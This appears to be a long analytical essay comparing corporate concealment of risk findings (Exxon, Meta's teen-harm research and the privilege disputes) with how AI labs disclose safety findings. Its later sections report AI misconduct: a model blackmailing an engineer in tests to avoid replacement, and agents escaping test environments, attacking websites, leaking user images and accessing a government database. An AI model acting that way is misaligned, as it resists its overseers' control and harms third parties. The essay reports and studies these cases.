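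Swarup's point about Mobil was better. A gap between Exxon's memos and Mobil's advertisements from before the merger doesn't show whether either company contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes responded with a 1983 Mobil status report. It noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", but it also gave an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. They also pointed out that the merged company kept publishing doubt after 1999. This is good evidence, though the evidence of Mobil's private views is a few documents rather than a count.

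In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tried to measure how much the company's scientists had known. They searched its available internal and published papers for every temperature projection, found 16 in 12 documents dated 1977 to 2003, and compared each one with observed temperatures. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

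A projection passed if it differed from the observed warming by no more than statistical error. Ten of the 16 projections passed on a simple comparison of temperature over time, and 12 passed on a second comparison that allowed for carbon dioxide not rising exactly as the forecasters had assumed. If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, ten of 12 passed the first comparison and nine passed the second. The published range of 63 to 83% comes from these four results.

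Wide error bars make this test easier to pass, so they also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, almost the same as the 69% average for 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

A forecaster can be right without having had good reason to be sure, and historians of asbestos and lead also disagree over this problem of hindsight. The uncertainty in Exxon's projections matters more than their accuracy for judging whether the company had good reason to be sure. Its average projection had a margin of error of about 21%, compared with 16% for the independent ones, and neither range came close to zero warming. Yet in 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really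 knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models "simply are not that good". Exxon's own projection from 1982 implied a difference of 1.3°C.

Exxon is nevertheless a poor example of a buried finding. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, and a spokesman told Scientific American that the company's climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. Supran and Oreskes stressed in 2017 that they were not asking whether the company had suppressed research. Its scientists mostly told other scientists what they believed, while its advertising gave newspaper readers a different impression. A frontier AI lab could do something similar by publishing a candid system card while its executives played down the same risks in interviews.

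Neither side of this dispute is neutral. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and Exxon hired the academic whose critical review Swarup cited. Exxon's spokesman said that "those who suggest 'we knew' are wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (2023). A New York judge dismissed a state lawsuit against the company in 2019, but that case was about whether Exxon had defrauded its shareholders over climate risks, so it did not settle whether the advertisements misled the public.

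### Social media and AI research

Scientists who study social media depend on the platforms for much of their data, and often for money. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 articles on the subject from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted employment, funding or collaboration with an employee as a tie if it fell within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

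They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could learn of one from the article itself in only 20%. Even among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

These figures may make the field look more compromised than it is. The most common tie was an earlier collaboration, which some scientists would not think to declare, and a project with Microsoft counts even if the article is about Facebook. But public records also miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors, the public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. They also estimate that only one article in five was free of industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate is less certain because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

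Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may have steered scientists towards studying users rather than product design, or they may have supported scientists who already preferred to study users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell which. They also did not test, as Barnes and Bero had, whether authors with industry ties reached conclusions more favourable to industry, and they did not test whether any company had hidden a finding.

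In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, drawn from more than 9,000 papers on generative AI. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and were dated January 2020 to March 2025. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people are using a model, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine or finance. About 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with these risks, compared with 6% of the universities'. They conclude that the companies "severely neglect" these risks.

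This study measures only what the labs publish, so a lab that studied persuasion thoroughly and kept the results secret would look the same as one that never studied it. The count also leaves out the labs' system cards. The universities' share is nearly as low, even though they have no chatbot to protect. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

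Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. But they rely on a news report about Google DeepMind, which might be publishing less for competitive reasons, and on a fall in publications between 2023 and 2024. To count the safety findings that labs withhold, an outsider would need a list of the tests the labs had run, like the one Turner and colleagues had for drug trials.

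### Why lawsuits cannot supply a rate

Nobody has such a list for the industries whose files came out through lawsuits. The archives contain only firms that somebody sued, and people mostly sue when they can see an injury and the company is rich enough to pay. The plaintiffs' lawyers then ask for proof that the company knew of a danger and did nothing, so they have little use for a memo showing that a manager read a worrying result and fixed the product a week later. A firm that announced the danger early may never face a suit that opens its files, and it leaves no scandal for a historian to investigate.

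Destroyed files and confidential settlements bias the record the other way, since the companies with the most damaging documents have the most reason to pay for a confidential settlement. These archives could therefore easily exaggerate how many firms hide dangers while understating how much those firms hid.

A small invented example shows why the archives can't reveal the true rate. Suppose that 1,000 firms each discover that their product is dangerous, and that lawsuits eventually open the files of 45 of them. Historians find that 36 of the 45, or 80%, hid the danger. Each row of this table would produce exactly that archive:

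| Firms that hid the danger | Chance that a lawsuit opens their files | Firms that disclosed it | Chance that a lawsuit opens their files | Files opened (hid / disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 900 | 1% | 36 / 9 |
| 400 | 9% | 600 | 1.5% | 36 / 9 |
| 900 | 4% | 100 | 9% | 36 / 9 |

The true rate of concealment is 10% in the first row, 40% in the second and 90% in the third. The odds of concealment in the archive equal the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely a concealing firm is than a non-concealing firm to have its files opened. In the first row, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 36, which gives 4 to 1. In the third, the true odds are 9 to 1 and the multiplier is four ninths, which also gives 4 to 1. Historians can observe only the product, so reading more documents from the same 45 firms will not separate the true odds from the multiplier.

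Honest firms could be more likely to end up in court, as in the third row, if concealment works well. People can't sue over a danger they have never heard of, but they can learn whom to blame from an honest announcement. The first row is more plausible for a product like cigarettes, since smokers at least knew what they had smoked and who made it. The third fits better with a chemical like PFOA, which people near Washington Works drank for years without knowing it was in their water.

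## Meta's internal research on teenagers, as shown in court

Lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are making public internal files that are only a few years old. Meta is also the closest comparison so far to a frontier AI lab, because it employs its own researchers, has lawyers review their work, and develops large AI models. Like a lab, it can often change its product after a bad result without giving up the business, although the features that keep teenagers scrolling also help it sell advertising.

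Outsiders first saw much of this research in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal papers that included 19 studies of teenagers' health, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center. That October, Meta's head of global affairs denied that the company commissioned research and then hid it. By October 2022 a federal court in California was handling many of the resulting lawsuits together, and a state court in Los Angeles was handling another group. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) described the documents from both sets of cases as embarrassing to tech companies. The states that sued Meta relied heavily on the company's own research, according to EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the lawsuits.

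### The study of people who left Facebook

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury. They asked selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week and then surveyed them. Those who deactivated it "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. American school districts suing the company made them public in a court filing and described them as causal evidence of harm.

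An experiment like this is usually better evidence than a survey that compares heavy users with light ones, because unhappy people may spend more time online. But it needs a comparison with similar people who kept their accounts, and one week is too short to show whether an improvement lasts. The findings also concern Facebook users generally, so they are limited evidence about teenagers on Instagram.

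TechSpot reports that people inside Meta attributed the results to negative press about social media. The objection is reasonable, because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it causes depression may expect to feel better without it. But bad press was not new in 2020, so anyone who thought it would ruin the study could have said so before it began. Meta could also have asked participants what they expected, or measured something that didn't rely on their own reports, such as sleep. Instead, it ended the research, much as the asbestos companies raised fair objections to Gardner's mouse experiments and then didn't fund the experiment that would have answered them.

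Some employees compared themselves with tobacco executives "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". The remark is quoted in After Babel, a newsletter founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, one of Meta's best-known critics. The remark is good evidence that staff were uneasy, but Project Mercury was much weaker evidence of harm than the tobacco companies had by the 1960s.

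Meta also has an argument for keeping its research private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that in August 2026 one of the company's senior data analysts told a Tennessee jury he had learned from a famous leak that such work would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". Journalists sometimes make too much of a small internal study. But that risk is a reason to publish the methods and limitations along with the results, and it can't explain why a company would stop a study that nobody outside the company had seen.

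### Lawyers among the researchers

Two former Meta researchers answered written questions from US senators after a hearing in September 2025. Sattizahn (2025) wrote that in areas the company considered "sensitive", including harm to children, its lawyers reviewed all research at every stage, from design to the sharing of results. The lawyers often told him he could not do a study because it would be "risky" for Meta to know what the data showed, and at other times they required changes before he could continue.

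The other researcher, Savage (2025), quoted Meta's reply that its lawyers had long worked with research teams and that there was "nothing controversial" about their advising researchers on privilege. Research on children raises legal questions, about consent and privacy for example, so any careful company would involve lawyers. But Sattizahn says the lawyers objected to the company having the knowledge. His answers are one former employee's account, but judges were able to look at similar advice directly in a dispute over four documents.

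### The ruling in Washington

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, and Meta began producing documents in January 2024. In 2025 the District's lawyers noticed that four of the documents seemed to contain legal advice and told Meta. The company took them back, claiming attorney-client privilege, and the District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that they weren't privileged.

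The documents were messages between Meta researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal litigation had begun. Williams read them privately and described them in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued on 23 October 2025. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove the parts of research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use them. In another, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The last concerned legal advice on a presentation for Meta's executives about harmful content that teenagers saw on its platforms. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work.

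Williams rejected two of the District's three arguments. Meta had not properly described the documents in its list of privileged material, but both sides broadly agreed that they contained privileged communications, and she had now read them. She also held that Meta had not given up its privilege by publicly denying that it buried research, because the executive who denied it had not revealed any legal advice or spoken to gain an advantage in court. A company can therefore make such a denial and still withhold legal advice that might contradict it. The judge in Minnesota's tobacco case was stricter about companies that advertised favourable research, though he was dealing with the research itself.

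Williams accepted the third argument, that the crime-fraud exception applied. In the District, a party that invokes the exception must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and that someone misused the advice. The exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in the federal litigation, and gave the company seven days to produce the documents.

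The judge added in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta actually committed a crime, fraud or misconduct by acting on the advice. Her ruling is therefore weaker evidence against the company than a verdict would be. Meta called the discussions "routine, appropriate" and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

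Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused on 5 January 2026, saying the company couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She also gave a new reason, that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud.

### Two California courts disagree

A week later, the federal judge overseeing discovery in the California litigation declined to apply the crime-fraud exception to the same four documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The judge agreed that privilege doesn't protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But this was the only misconduct at issue, so the decision depended on whether any evidence had been lost.

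Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, goes through the judge's reasoning document by document. The messages about removing material concerned the proposal for a study called MYST. The researchers had discussed changing the proposal's wording, but one of them wrote that "ultimately" it did not change. Meta had already produced seven versions of the study. The messages about blocking or redesigning research referred to the same study. The judge found nothing in the redacted lines about changing or destroying evidence.

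The slide deck for executives was a harder case, because the lawyers had suggested several edits and the deck changed. But Meta still had the earlier versions, and the judge reasoned that the plaintiffs hadn't lost any evidence if they could compare the text before and after the lawyers' advice.

Meta's statement that it had deleted nothing therefore held up on the evidence before the judge. But Meta had not given the plaintiffs the versions of the proposal, study documents and slides that predated the advice. The judge ordered Meta to hand them over and allowed the plaintiffs to raise the issue again if it did not, or if the versions turned out not to exist.

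The federal judge attributed the disagreement with Williams partly to differences between District of Columbia law and the law that applies in California's federal courts. The federal judge also accepted sworn statements from the employees involved, while Williams refused to consider more evidence after reading the documents. But the main difference seems to be what each counted as misconduct. For Williams, it was enough that lawyers had tried to make Meta's liability harder to see, whereas the federal judge looked for signs that evidence had been lost.

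On 15 January the state court in Los Angeles also refused to apply the exception. The judge held that a company's lawyers can advise it privately on what to study next, how to describe the research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The plaintiffs can still tell a jury that Meta changed a study or didn't publish it, but they can't see the legal advice that may have led to the decision.

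This rule is workable for research that exists, but it works badly for the studies Sattizahn describes, which never happened. If a lawyer persuades a team not to collect the data, there is no earlier version to compare, and under the state judge's reasoning the conversation is also privileged. The plaintiffs might learn of the planned study only if somebody had written a proposal.

### The argument about chilling legal advice

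Meta asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court's clear error before the case is over. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, supported the request in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). Both groups said they took no position on the consumer protection claims.

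The groups argued that almost any advice on reducing legal risk makes it harder for an opponent to prove a case, so "obfuscating" liability is far too vague a test. Lawyers routinely warn employees not to write things like "this is negligence" in their notes, because a jury may mistake one person's guess for the company's conclusion. They also objected to Williams's later reason. Companies often face fraud allegations, and the groups feared that any plaintiff who made one could then demand the company's legal advice.

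They predicted that employees would hesitate to consult lawyers and that some companies would censor their own internal communications instead. They quoted the US Supreme Court's remark that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all".

The criticism of the word "obfuscating" is persuasive, because on a broad reading it would cover a lawyer who corrects an exaggeration. The prediction about behaviour is plausible too, but the groups supported it with legal authorities and gave no example of a company that had stopped asking for advice. Their warning about self-censorship is awkward for Meta, because Williams described its lawyers as already telling researchers what to leave out of their work.

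The tobacco litigation offers a narrower test than either side's. The special master in Minnesota refused privilege for lawyers' scientific work, and a court could ask whether a lawyer who removes figures from a researcher's slides is doing scientific work too. Williams didn't need to decide that, because she assumed the documents were privileged and went straight to the exceptions.

The Court of Appeals refused to intervene on 16 July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court said it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) likewise summarised the decision as holding that Williams had made no clear and indisputable error. The court therefore left her orders in place without saying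 she was right. Companies still can't be sure which of the two approaches a court will take, and a document that one court protects may become public through another.

### The slides that Instagram's chief executive didn't see

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, claiming that the company had hidden its platforms' harm to young people. According to Law360's *In re*, a running summary of the federal litigation, the judge told Meta on 20 August that one of its in-house lawyers was "absolutely wrong" about the standard for claiming privilege. The states then asked her to make Meta review all its privilege claims again, arguing that the lawyer could hardly have used the wrong standard for only one document.

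On 25 August the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before it reached the company's chief executive, in order to minimise his "litigation exposure risk". He told the court, "this is all news to me".

This evidence exposes a weakness in the January federal ruling. If Meta keeps both versions of a presentation, the court loses nothing, because plaintiffs can compare them years later. But the executive who could have acted on the missing data never knew another version existed. His surprise was also convenient for him, since it is hard to accuse someone of ignoring figures he never saw, but the lawyers seem to have intended that. At a frontier AI lab, the person who decides whether to release a model could miss a safety finding in the same way, even if the lab never deleted a file.

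Meta and the states announced a settlement the next day, little more than a week into the trial, and the jury never reached a verdict on whether Meta had hidden anything. Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement quickly but raised concerns about how the company was handling privilege. On 2 September, lawyers for personal-injury plaintiffs asked her to appoint a special master to check Meta's privilege claims, citing her finding that some redactions in trial exhibits were "entirely inappropriate". Her rulings covered particular exhibits, so they don't show how many of Meta's other privilege claims were wrong.

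### What the settlement requires

Meta's settlement with about fifty attorneys general is worth up to $17.1 billion, paid over ten years. Around $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether competitors such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar obligations. PBS reports that Meta's own figure of $18 billion apparently includes a large award for Texas. According to the California Attorney General, the allegations included a claim that Meta had misled the public about the existence and severity of the risks to young people. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

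In its announcement, Meta (2026) emphasised changes to the apps, including daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off and default blocks at night. The settlement's terms on access to information are more relevant to AI labs. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor will have access to the Meta staff, systems, raw data, and internal documents and communications it needs to judge whether Meta is complying with the terms.

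The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the deal, and that the court order New Mexico won against Meta earlier in August includes no comparable arrangement.

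This is much better access than outsiders normally have. Section 8(e) left DuPont to decide what EPA should see, while Meta's auditor can ask for internal documents and question the staff. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta keeps its promises about the apps, not whether it has been honest about its research. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

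The settlement does not appear to create a public document depository. Bansal and Hendrix describe its terms in detail and mention nothing like the collections that the tobacco companies had to fund or the release that Fleet Farm agreed to. The public will therefore depend mainly on what judges unseal. More documents will probably come out, since thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, but a company could keep much of the remaining record closed by settling those cases privately.

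The settlement also provides for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, Scientific American reports. The foundation's value will depend heavily on who chooses its studies and whether its scientists can publish without Meta's approval. Tobacco companies promised independent research in 1954, then let their lawyers select some of the projects. The foundation will also need Meta's data. If Meta funded the research but controlled access to that data, it could still decide which questions the foundation could answer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O’Connor et al., 2025) argues that technology companies' advantages in information and funding call for both new safeguards and stronger existing ones.

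### The documents released in October

More files became public in October 2026, after the settlement. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, they show that Meta had an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, who links social media to worsening mental health. Meanwhile, the company rejected its own staff's attempts to study how social media affected teenagers' health.

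Researchers disagree about Haidt's conclusions, and Meta is entitled to argue that he is wrong. But a company that wants scientists to reject a claim would normally want to collect evidence against it, and Meta was well placed to do so. It may have turned the studies down for other reasons, such as cost or doubts about their design, but it was still trying to influence what academics said about teenagers' health while declining to find out more itself.

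## What is known about how AI labs handle their own safety findings

Meta's files became public through lawsuits by people who blamed its apps for harm. No lawsuit has yet produced a comparable archive from a frontier AI lab, so the evidence on how labs treat bad news is fragmentary and varies widely in reliability. A lab's publications show what it admits but are poor evidence of what it leaves out. An outside evaluator who has read internal records can sometimes spot the omissions. A court complaint contains one side's untested claims, and a news story based on unnamed sources is hard to check.

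### What the labs have published

Some of the most alarming findings about AI models come from the labs' own system cards. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test set in an invented company. The model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails suggested that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic also disclosed in the system card that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

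Anthropic's publication of its blackmail test is good evidence of candour, because outsiders would probably never have heard of the test otherwise. R.J. Reynolds, by contrast, kept quiet about its mouse experiments. But readers still can't tell which other tests Anthropic ran, because they have no list like the public registry of drug trials.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports with long arguments about how dangerous its models are. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on limitations, with headings such as "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". It also has a section on redaction, since the public version is shorter than the one the company keeps.

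OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had more real incidents to disclose. In July 2026 it revealed that some of its experimental agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two months later the company was still trying to establish how much else its agents had done, according to two people briefed on the matter (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). On 25 September it announced that agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether the images identified real people. Axios covered the disclosure in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026).

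That month OpenAI also paused training for a second time. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had escaped from a secure environment again the previous weekend, despite the improvements OpenAI had made after July. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

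The July disclosure is weaker evidence of OpenAI's candour than the blackmail test is of Anthropic's, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack. Outside researchers were also publishing their own discoveries on the day OpenAI announced the image leak. OpenAI deserves more credit for announcing the September escape within about a week. Notifying the affected organisations was also useful because they could check their systems, whereas people in Lubeck drank PFOA for years before anybody told them. But OpenAI has refused to date the images, so outsiders can't work out how long the leak went unreported.

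### What METR was able to check

The best evidence so far comes from the evaluator METR, which investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer is a safety finding because a lab whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can test the results. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for this acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

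METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), an online summary of the project. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

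The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR was able to compare it with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

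Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but it didn't mention that the company itself considered the opposite plausible. Its safety policy also used the number two, so the statement left out the company's uncertainty on the point where readers most needed to know about it. This is probably the clearest documented case of a lab expressing more certainty in public than in private.

The gap between the private and public versions of Anthropic's Risk Report is small compared with those in the older archives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic had also given METR the private version. Readers learned about the difference within three months, whereas smokers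 waited decades to read what Teague and Rodgman had written.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly after that. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's report may have prompted the change. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that misleads them, so its lawyers had their own reasons to be careful.

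METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Both the February and the August reports seem to have been too reassuring, although two reports are too few to establish a pattern.

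### The terms of access

In one of METR's reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause great harm by pursuing goals nobody had intended. METR agreed that they would read only the company's internal risk report and that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it entirely. Vandiver Brown had demanded much the same power over the Saranac Laboratory's findings. Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor redacted any of it. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after the company's feedback but kept their conclusions.

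The November assessment had better terms. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that a redaction existed and whether a finding depended on it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

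Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow further progress. This is a serious loss because anyone judging how soon the danger might grow would want to read that part first. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. METR was less comfortable with them and, according to Brinsa, recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

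METR's evidence was also limited. It worked from records and interviews, did not ask to try the unreleased models, and could not compel Anthropic to comply when it declined a request. The special master in Minnesota, by comparison, had the backing of a judge who could punish the tobacco companies for refusing.

OpenAI has also let outsiders test the system it uses to monitor its agents internally. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks on the tests and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

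Labs still largely decide for themselves whether to grant this sort of access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A lab can therefore be unusually open with one evaluator while turning another away, and outsiders can't assume that the first examined what the second would have.

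### What the lawsuits allege

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state argues that poor safeguards violated its consumer protection law and created a public nuisance. Californian cities and counties also used public nuisance law against the lead paint makers. The state is seeking financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

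In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. His press release gives the figure as "at least 80", as Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) noted. Companies rarely invent facts that hurt them, so the number is probably about right, though the public has it only from Bonta, who is suing the company.

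It is less clear that OpenAI hid these incidents, as the headline *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) says, because by then it had sent notices to more than 100 organisations. The number of organisations notified can't be compared directly with the 81 incidents, since a single loss of control could affect several organisations or none. The public still has no full list of the incidents, and Bonta says he doesn't either.

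Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people before the attack by assuring the public that it tested its experimental models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it knew that the safeguards were inadequate and was breaking its own policies. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had got out.

If OpenAI staff saw the signs and carried on, their conduct would resemble DuPont's decision not to report the PFOA it had measured in tap water. If they missed the signs, OpenAI had poor monitoring but no finding to hide. The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which is embarrassing but fits better with having missed the signs. If the case reaches discovery, internal logs and messages could settle whether staff saw them.

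Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Companies often resist broad subpoenas, and some of the details might help attackers. But a state investigator can usually receive sensitive material confidentially, so that risk is a weaker reason to withhold the details from Bonta than from the public.

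OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its safeguards and transparency, according to AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026). On the day of the suit, it also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. These promises concern the future and leave open what the company knew in July and what it has since kept from the state.

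Four advocacy groups brought a broader case the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, cites press reports of incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database and another in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

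The groups rely heavily on what the companies have said in public. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These groups could find much of their evidence in interviews and a securities filing, while the plaintiffs who sued tobacco companies needed a leak and years of discovery to prove what executives privately believed.

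### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, is weaker evidence but more worrying if true. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe.

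The story has too many sources, at two rival companies, to come from one resentful person. Unnamed employees may still exaggerate, and their opinions about a model are not test results. The near-consensus among tobacco scientists in 1958 stayed private for decades, but some AI lab employees have spoken publicly, including a few who resigned or lost their jobs. Bonta's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

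If labs keep their strongest models for internal use, the public may also lose its main source of safety findings, because labs normally publish system cards when they release a model. Anthropic's August report has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, but nobody outside the company can yet check how complete that coverage is.

### The four practices at the AI labs

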